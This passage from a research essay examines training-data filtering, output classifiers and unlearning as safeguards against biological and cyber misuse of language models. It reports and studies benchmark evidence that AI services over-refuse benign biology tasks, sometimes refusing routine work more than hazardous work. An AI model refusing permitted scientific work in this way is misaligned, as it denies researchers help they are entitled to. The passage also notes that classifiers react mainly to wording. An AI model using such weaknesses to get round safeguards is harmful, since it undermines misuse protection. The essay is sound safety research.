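Maini et al. and Li et al. suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. EleutherAI's researchers thought this couldn't be the whole explanation, because their own filter had worked well on biology. They proposed that the explanation applies to propensities (general tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests) but not to precise knowledge. A model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact, but it can't state a scientific fact correctly without having learned it, and that fact may appear in only a small part of the corpus.

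This would explain why prompts with examples worked so well against the filtered model. A few examples of compliance show the model all the behaviour it needs to copy, but a few biology questions with answers usually don't contain the answer to the next question.

Casper and colleagues read the evidence in a similar way, as does the *International AI Safety Report*, in which Bengio and colleagues find filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. However, a niche scientific topic is narrow but precise, and it appears in few documents, so EleutherAI's hypothesis implies that it should be easy to filter. Casper and colleagues instead group niche topics with toxicity, as cases where filtering has not produced durable safeguards. The protein experiments also complicate the role of breadth, because removing only the viruses that infect humans had most of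 the effect on average viral loss that a much broader filter had. The breadth of a subject may matter less than whether the remaining text can replace what the filter removed.

The experiments also measured success differently. In biology, a filter succeeds if the model can't answer a hazardous question, even if it tries. In the tests of behaviour, the model had to refuse. A filter that fails to produce refusals could still be useful for removing hazardous biology knowledge. The two goals don't always conflict. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, though the same may not hold for toxic language.

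### Where cyber skill falls

EleutherAI's hypothesis combines two conditions that often occur together in biology: the model has to produce something precise, and few documents teach it how. Cyber skill meets only the first. An attack on a program fails unless it is exactly right, so a model can't succeed by adopting a hostile tone. But models learn to read and test programs from an enormous amount of ordinary text, much as they pick up general tendencies.

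Details of a particular known flaw are more like dangerous biological knowledge, and a filter could probably keep many of them out of a model's weights. But filtering them would help less than in biology if the model can look them up or work them out from the program.

The value of filtering out security text to limit a model's cyber security skill depends on how much of that skill the model could learn from ordinary code anyway. Roland and colleagues' loss figures can't settle this, because they don't measure the skill.

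To find out, researchers would have to filter security text from a corpus, keep the ordinary code, train models on the rest, and test them on unfamiliar programs. If the models were much worse at building attacks but still good at writing and repairing software, cyber security would be more like biology than it seems. If they knew less about published flaws but found new ones just as well, the filter would have removed the facts but not the skill. The models would also need the usual post-training on programming tasks before the test, because filtering offers no protection if post-training erases its effect.

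## Do filters on a model's outputs meet the same difficulty?

A model that learned to find software flaws from ordinary code will have that skill even if its developer filters the training data carefully. An output classifier leaves the skill in place and blocks particular answers, so it could in principle let the model repair programs but not attack them. This works only if the classifier can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, and the two may look the same where harmful and benign knowledge are entangled.

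### How Anthropic's classifiers work

The best-documented output classifiers are the ones Anthropic preferred to corpus filtering, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). They are based on a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may and may not help with. The chemical-weapons version permits categories such as explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and forbids categories such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

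A language model without the usual refusals then writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers translate and reword these examples to add variety, mix in a large pool of harmless text, and fine-tune two classifiers on the result. One scores each incoming request, and the other scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. If either score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

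The permitted categories matter most for entangled subjects because they provide harmless examples from the same field as the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues' baseline, which refused many ordinary virology questions, had no such examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that scores an answer together with the request it responds to. To save computing power, the paper also added a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal states that the main model already computes. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier, and the final score combines the two. Because the probe sends a flagged exchange to the classifier rather than blocking it, it can flag many harmless exchanges without users noticing.

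### Refusal rates and computing costs

Anthropic has published several refusal rates, which differ in what the classifiers covered and how the researchers measured the rates. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Subject | Traffic | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | CBRN | Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version | CBRN | Claude.ai | about 1.74% |
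| 2025 improved version | Chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| 2026 version | CBRN | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 queries | 0.05% |

The 2025 chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost of the 2026 version at about 1%. EleutherAI's corpus filter added less than 1% to the cost of training, which a developer pays once, while an output classifier adds to the cost of every answer.

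Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, about 19 extra in 5,000 conversations. The 0.05% is a refusal rate per query, measured in a shadow deployment, a trial in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also lists a rate of 0.073% for the older design, which would make the improvement about a third. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower still.

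The choice of threshold and rules seems to matter more than the change in design. The prototype refused 44% of traffic because the researchers had prioritized resistance to attacks. They later lowered the rate by adding many more permitted categories to the constitution, resetting the thresholds and using more varied training examples.

### What a low average leaves out

Most people who use a chatbot never ask about pathogens or software exploits, so a classifier can refuse a large share of the requests in those subjects and still have a very low overall rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of all requests are legitimate but lie near the boundary, that the classifier refuses half of them, and that it lets everything else through:

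overall refusal rate = share of requests near the boundary × share of those that the classifier refuses

overall refusal rate = 0.1% × 50% = 0.05%

A virologist who sends 40 such requests in every 100 would get 20 refusals, which is 400 times the average rate. The overall rate would also be 0.05% if 1% of requests lay near the boundary and the classifier refused one in 20 of them, so we can't tell from that figure alone which case holds.

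The way developers set thresholds adds to the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tuned classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This limits the average refusal rate, but refusals can still concentrate where harmless and harmful requests get similar scores. In one comparison, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even with both set to the same 0.1% rate. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

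### Refusals among biologists

Three benchmarks from 2026 directly test how AI services respond to requests near the boundary between dangerous and benign knowledge. They test each service as a whole, so a refusal may come from an output classifier or from the model's own training.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the target. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They ran each prompt five times on 19 models.

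| Model | Benign tasks refused | Borderline tasks refused | Dual-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use task, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused more than twice as many benign tasks. Grok 4.20 separated the two groups best, with a gap of 79 percentage points between its refusal rates on dual-use and benign tasks, compared with 23 for Opus 4.7. A cautious developer might still prefer Opus 4.7, since Grok attempted almost a fifth of the dual-use tasks. However, those tasks also had a legitimate research framing, so refusing all of them isn't obviously right.

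Almost all the refusals from Anthropic's models contained the same general safety-policy reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter rather than case-by-case reasoning. The filter did distinguish between types of work, since the models refused every borderline task in seven of the eight types but only 35% of the borderline requests for data-analysis code.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, refused 96.4% of the hazardous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Its mistaken refusals clustered in subjects close to the boundary between the two. Most other models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but many also answered most of the hazardous ones.

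Stricter filtering can block many more hazardous prompts with little effect on harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of hazardous prompts that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Its refusal rate for hazardous prompts is still well below Sonnet's 96.4%. If classifier scores overlap as in the bell curves earlier, catching the last few percent of hazardous prompts means refusing many more harmless ones.

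BioTIER probably also understates what professionals lose. Of the 398 prompts that a model is supposed to refuse, 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask about. A model gets credit for refusing these even though a virologist might need the answers.

The third benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), covers longer tasks that AI agents carry out with data and software. It contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hazard that takes some analysis to recognise. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

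Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter before the model began reasoning about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters respond mainly to wording. Their test probably exaggerates the contrast, because the routine tasks contained more alarming vocabulary than the hazardous ones. When they asked models to assess a task's risk instead of doing the task, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised slightly more of the hazards, but too few tasks got past the filters for a firm conclusion.

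Refusals also do more damage in long tasks, because one refusal can stop the whole task. If each of a project's 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of being refused, the chance that at least one is refused is 64%.

### What an output classifier can and can't separate

An output classifier avoids some of the problems of corpus filtering. A useful paper with two hazardous sentences can stay in the corpus, because the classifier only needs to block answers that repeat those sentences. Facts with both benign and harmful uses are also easier to handle, because the classifier can allow an answer telling a patient that insulin lowers blood sugar but block the same fact in a conversation about harming someone.

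People who mean harm seldom say so, and they can lie about their purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could therefore send identical requests. Even a better classifier can't tell identical texts apart, so the model's developer has to refuse both people, help both, or find out who they are.

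Developers can at least revise an output classifier much faster than a corpus filter, and the change in Gemini took only weeks. But revision can also weaken protection. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER's hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%.

A classifier can't protect the knowledge in an open-weight model's weights, which leaves only the refusals the model learned in training. Among the open-weight models in BioTIER, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1% of the hazardous prompts.

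### Broad blocks and restricted access

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it couldn't reliably separate dangerous biology queries from benign ones, so it blocked almost all of them. The model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic knew this would affect many legitimate users, but says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

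In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. This mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests to Fable 5 in virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledges it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The retrained classifier could separate ordinary medicine from hazardous biology, but Anthropic continued to block the research subjects where the two are most entangled.

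Anthropic has made its cyber security restrictions more precise. In September 2026, it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the new model could look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Partly for this reason, it expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. The change fits the suggestion that turning a flaw into an attack takes extra steps, which a classifier may be able to recognise. Security engineers still face broad restrictions, because the system also redirects requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences) and for scans of compiled programs to weaker models. Anthropic doesn't say what share of their legitimate requests it redirects.

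Anthropic deals with the work it still blocks by checking the user. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted through a Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for a later model. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and says the company considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

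These programmes are fairly good evidence that broad exclusion has replaced fine separation for professional biology at Anthropic. They don't prove that finer separation is impossible. The model was new and unusually capable, and Anthropic had had little time to improve the classifier. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin, because it considers the possible harm catastrophic. A developer less worried about that harm could allow more requests with the same classifier. But even a more precise classifier wouldn't distinguish a harmless user from a dangerous one if both sent the same request.

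Information about the user can help with that case, but a corpus filter has no access to it. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Anthropic found one proposed project more suspicious because of its link to a military research institute. The report also suggests that vetting users by their scientific credentials wouldn't rule out misuse, since some of the people Anthropic banned were researchers.

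Vetting also leaves out many legitimate users for now. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that other biology and chemistry researchers will be limited to its Opus models for now. The effect on them is much like a broad corpus filter's, because the most capable model they can use for other work won't help with their own field.

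## How would one test whether filtering carries over from easy to hard content?

A convincing test would filter subjects increasingly entangled with benign knowledge out of otherwise identical corpora, train a model on each corpus, and compare the damage to wanted and unwanted knowledge. Nobody seems to have done this with language models. Maiwald and colleagues compared two levels of overlap in protein models, and most other experiments filtered a single subject or averaged over several. Most parts of a better design already exist in separate studies.

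### Measuring entanglement before training

Researchers should choose a measure of entanglement, and rank their subjects by it, before they train any filtered models. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by calling the subject entangled. Zhao and colleagues followed this order for unlearning when they sorted images into forget sets of low, medium and high entanglement. For a text corpus, there are at least three candidates:

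- Classifier overlap is the share of benign neighbouring text that a filter would remove if it caught 95% of the forget domain.
- Document sharing is the share of forget-domain text that appears in mostly benign documents.
- Transfer is how much a model learns about the forget domain from benign neighbouring text alone.

To measure transfer, researchers could train three small models on equal amounts of different text and test each on the forget domain:

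transfer = (loss after unrelated text − loss after benign neighbouring text) ÷ (loss after unrelated text − loss after forget-domain text)

If the three losses were 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 nats, transfer would be 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%. The three kinds of text need the same format, or a model might do better only because it has learned how a scientific paper is laid out. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by putting general scientific papers in their ordinary corpus and processing them the same way as the restricted papers.

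These measures can disagree. French sentences scattered through English web pages score high on document sharing, but a classifier can easily spot them and English teaches a model little French. Lisp code is also easy to spot, yet a model can learn many of the ideas behind it from other programming languages. These disagreements help predict which filters will fail. If only document sharing is high, a token-level filter should succeed where a document-level filter fails. If transfer is high, both should work poorly, because even a perfect filter would leave in the benign text from which the model can learn the subject. Transfer is therefore probably the best basis for ranking subjects.

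However, measuring transfer by loss can overstate it. A model that has read one cake recipe can predict most of the words in another with the same ingredients, so its loss would be low, but it may still get the quantities wrong. Researchers should therefore also test transfer with questions about the details that matter.

A less demanding option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from a hazardous topic. The results are mostly sensible, but the article ranked closest to a wartime herbicide is about a music album of the same name.

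A measure that works for one method of removing knowledge may also fail for another. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scores facts by how strongly they are connected to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often. One unlearning method weakened this pattern, but after another, based on gradient ascent, the well-connected facts were the least likely to survive. So a score developed for unlearning may not predict the results of filtering.

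### Studies that varied entanglement directly

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters. They varied how entangled biology, the forget domain, was with other subjects inside the model. To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking in five of the models, for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training or for all of it. The sixth model had no masking. They didn't delete the parameters reserved for biology after training.

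The researchers then compared the models' internal states on biology articles and on other articles. By three measures, including the entanglement score from Zhao and colleagues, biology became more separate as the share of training with masking grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%.

Next, they applied three unlearning methods to all six models. Once each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, they measured how much its loss on unrelated subjects had risen. With a version of gradient ascent, the damage to unrelated subjects was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the model without masking. With RMU, which caused very little damage in any model, it was also about four times smaller. The third method pushes a model's weights away from their original values while training it on the text to be kept. With this method, the damage was only 1.3 times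 smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

Neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, were a harder test because the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. The fourfold difference remained with gradient ascent. The third method produced the same order, but the margins of error overlapped, and RMU produced no clear order.

This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage in language models, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same throughout. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have affected more than just entanglement. In earlier work with similar settings, full masking left a model much worse at biology even before anyone deleted the reserved parameters. The most separated models may therefore have had less biology to forget, and a further rise of 0.4 nats may not reflect the same amount of forgetting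 in every model.

The experiment also shows that entanglement inside a model depends partly on how a developer trains it. All six models were trained on the same articles, but the collateral damage from unlearning differed by up to a factor of four. A corpus filter can't use these differences because it is applied before training. A test of filtering therefore has to measure entanglement in the text, or in what models learn from it.

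*RapidUn* (2025), a paper on another unlearning method, varies the text instead. The researchers chose retained examples that were increasingly similar to the forgotten ones, raising the average similarity from 0.20 to 0.75. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7% with a baseline method and by 1.5% with their own. Because the damage from overlap depended heavily on the method, a test of filtering should include more than one kind of filter.

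### Choosing what to remove and what to keep

The forget sets should range from distinct to entangled but otherwise be as similar as possible. They should contain the same amount of text, and the unfiltered model should know each subject about equally well. Otherwise, a subject might seem resistant to filtering only because the unfiltered model had never learned much about it, as may have happened with some viruses in the protein study.

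Real subjects will never match perfectly, so researchers could also plant invented facts in the training data. Studies of inference have already trained models on made-up people and creatures. The same invented facts could appear on separate pages in one corpus and inside useful articles in a second. In a third, other articles would also imply them. Any difference in the results would then come from the facts' surroundings. A few thousand planted facts don't amount to a scientific field, though, so this should supplement the test on real subjects.

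Each forget set should be tested with retain sets at the same distances from it. If researchers tested a distinct subject against its distant neighbours and an entangled subject against its close ones, they would exaggerate the difference between the two. Rinberg and colleagues provide a useful example, a benchmark of 352,961 questions graded by distance from 584 topics in WMDP-Bio. All eight unlearning methods they tested on it did the most damage close to the target. Earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had found only minimal losses. The models also did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the nearest topics, which suggests that unlearning had overfitted to the original questions.

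Researchers could run this benchmark on the filtered and unfiltered models that EleutherAI has released, without pretraining any of their own. The results would show how far the damage from filtering a real corpus spreads, though only for one subject.

Researchers should also decide in advance how much damage is small enough to be negligible. A test may find no statistically significant damage only because it was too small to detect it. Maiwald and colleagues handled this well by testing whether the change on non-viral proteins was reliably within 0.02 nats of zero.

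### Building the filter

A developer will usually have clear examples of hazardous text but few labelled examples of borderline text. To reproduce this, researchers should train a filter on the distinct subjects only and then apply it to the entangled ones. The filter would be trained to recognise a broader category, such as medicine, that includes all the forget sets, using examples from only its most distinctive branches. This design would avoid the overlap in EleutherAI's study, where the filter and the test questions drew on the same papers. Chen and colleagues came closest to this test when they trained a classifier on synthetic answers and applied it to real web pages.

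Two further filters would help explain a failure. One would use labels from every subject. The other would be a perfect filter, using records of where each text came from to remove exactly the forget-domain text. If the filter built on distinct subjects failed on an entangled one but the fully labelled filter worked, better labels would fix the problem. If even the perfect filter failed, the model would be learning the subject from benign text.

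Researchers should also add labelling errors deliberately to learn how accurate a filter needs to be. *Beyond Data Filtering* hid a known share of the labels at random. A harder test would hide the labels of the documents that look most benign.

The text that replaces what a filter removes also affects the results, so researchers should choose it by the same rule for every subject. EleutherAI's rule, for example, was to add science documents that had passed its classifier. Researchers should try a second rule in at least one case, because benign text from the same field could help the model infer what is missing.

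### Testing what the model still knows

Every comparison should include several model sizes and filter strengths. Rathi and Radford varied both, which let them compare filters that had removed the same amount of medical knowledge. If each filter is tested at only one setting, one can look better just because it is stricter.

The tests should cover tasks as well as facts, because a filter may remove one and leave the other. Maiwald and colleagues used three kinds of task for this reason. Loss alone can also mislead, because a model that gives all the relevant words extremely low probabilities will have a higher loss even if it can still tell which of them is correct. *Beyond Data Filtering* corrected for this in its Spanish experiment before comparing models. In its Wikipedia experiment, it checked that the damage was spread across many biology words and not caused by a few extreme cases.

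To judge a filter by how much training it takes to recover the knowledge, one needs a reference model that has never seen the forget domain. Without one, fast recovery could mean either that the filter left knowledge behind or that the subject is easy to learn. The perfect filter would provide such a model, which Hu and colleagues call the "gold standard" for judging unlearning. If the reference model needed 100 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model, and a model trained with an ordinary filter needed only 25 million, the ordinary filter probably left much of the knowledge behind.

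Even then, how much training a model needs to recover depends on more than how much knowledge it is missing. In *DETER*, a model with a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to recover from document filtering. Applying RMU to the filtered model made it much worse at medical questions, but it still needed only 0.15 million tokens to recover. The researchers also trained a model on the same filtered corpus while regularly using some of the removed documents to make it worse at predicting medical text. That model needed 2.09 million tokens, although it had seen more medical text than the filtered one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise reports that recovery speed can change without any change in a model's training data or outputs.

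### A worked example

Suppose researchers test three subjects in models with 600 million and 6 billion parameters. The subjects have transfer scores of 5%, 30% and 70%, and are labelled distinct, intermediate and entangled. All the numbers in this example are invented. For each subject and model size, the researchers make the filter stricter until loss on closely related retained text rises by 0.05 nats. They then calculate how much forget loss they have gained for each unit of retain loss:

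selectivity = rise in forget loss ÷ rise in retain loss

If the forget loss rises from 2.40 to 2.90 nats while the retain loss rises by the fixed 0.05, selectivity is 0.50 ÷ 0.05, or 10. A selectivity of 1 would mean the filter harms wanted knowledge as much as unwanted knowledge. Fixing the retain loss increase avoids dividing by a number close to zero. If a filter removes a whole subject without raising the retain loss that much, researchers should report the two losses separately.

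The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Model size | Distinct | Intermediate | Entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering carries over | 600 million | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Filtering carries over | 6 billion | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| It fails only on hard content | 600 million | 10 | 7 | 1.5 |
| It fails only on hard content | 6 billion | 14 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Small models misled us | 600 million | 10 | 9 | 8 |
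| Small models misled us | 6 billion | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |

If filtering carries over, selectivity falls only slightly as entanglement increases, at both sizes. The researchers might decide beforehand that selectivity must be at least half as high for the entangled subject as for the distinct one. If filtering fails only on hard content, selectivity is just as high for the distinct subject but close to 1 for the entangled one, at both sizes. Researchers who tested only distinct subjects couldn't tell these two outcomes apart, however large their models.

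If results from small models are misleading, filtering would appear to carry over in the smaller model but not in the larger one. That could happen if larger models were much better at learning the subject from benign text. A study of small models would miss this even if it covered every level of entanglement. Small models could also make filtering look worse than it is in larger ones, for example if selectivity for the entangled subject rose from 1.5 to 6 as models grew.

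Random variation matters too, especially in the retain loss. Suppose a selectivity of 8 comes from a forget loss of 0.40 ± 0.02 and a retain loss of 0.05 ± 0.01. The true selectivity could be as low as 6.3 or as high as 10.5. The difference between 10 and 8 would then mean little, but a drop to 1.5 would be hard to attribute to random variation. Training each model several times would narrow the range.

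Published results from *DETER* give an idea of real values. For document filtering, the rise in loss on medical questions divided by the rise on biology questions is 2.8, 4.1, 3.4 and 2.9 as models grow from 113 million to about a billion parameters. These figures come from questions rather than running text, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. They also show no steady trend with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the compute slowdown from document filtering increased with size. Researchers who chose their measure after seeing the results could therefore report either a trend with scale or none.

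### Costs, proxies and secrecy

Each model has to be trained from scratch. Training one with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, or closer to $60,000 at the computing price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The worked example needs 13 models of each size, made up of one unfiltered model and 12 filtered ones (four filter strengths for each of the three subjects). Training each of the larger models three times would cost about $780,000 at the lower price. The smaller models would cost only about $200 each if researchers also trained them on a tenth as much text. EleutherAI did all its pretraining for $476,000, so a well-funded research group could afford a reduced version of the test.

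The cost rises quickly with model size because larger models are usually also trained on more text. A model with 60 billion parameters and ten times the text would cost about $2 million per run, which probably limits such tests to large companies and governments, so it makes sense to find the most informative settings with small models first. Filtering only the last part of training would be cheaper, but it would miss what models learn earlier.

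It is harder to test whether results for harmless subjects apply to real hazards. Researchers can partly check this without training a model on hazardous text. They can measure classifier overlap and document sharing for a real hazardous subject and compare them with the same measurements for the harmless proxies. If the real subject is more entangled than the hardest proxy, the experiment doesn't cover it. Even if the two are similarly entangled, the results may not transfer, because the subjects may differ in other ways, such as how many separate details a person would need. Measuring transfer would require training a small model on the hazardous text under secure conditions.

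A test on a real hazard would also have to stay partly secret, because the forget set would be a ready-made collection of dangerous material and detailed results could reveal which documents matter most. EleutherAI withheld the text its filters had removed even though it was working with a proxy. A public body could run the test confidentially and publish only the selectivity figures. The UK AI Security Institute is a natural candidate, since its researchers worked on both the EleutherAI and the protein experiments.

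But outsiders would then have to trust the institute's choice of forget and retain sets, and a poor choice could produce almost any result. The institute could make its figures more credible by publishing the full design in advance and running the same code on a public proxy. Others could then check everything except the hazardous text.
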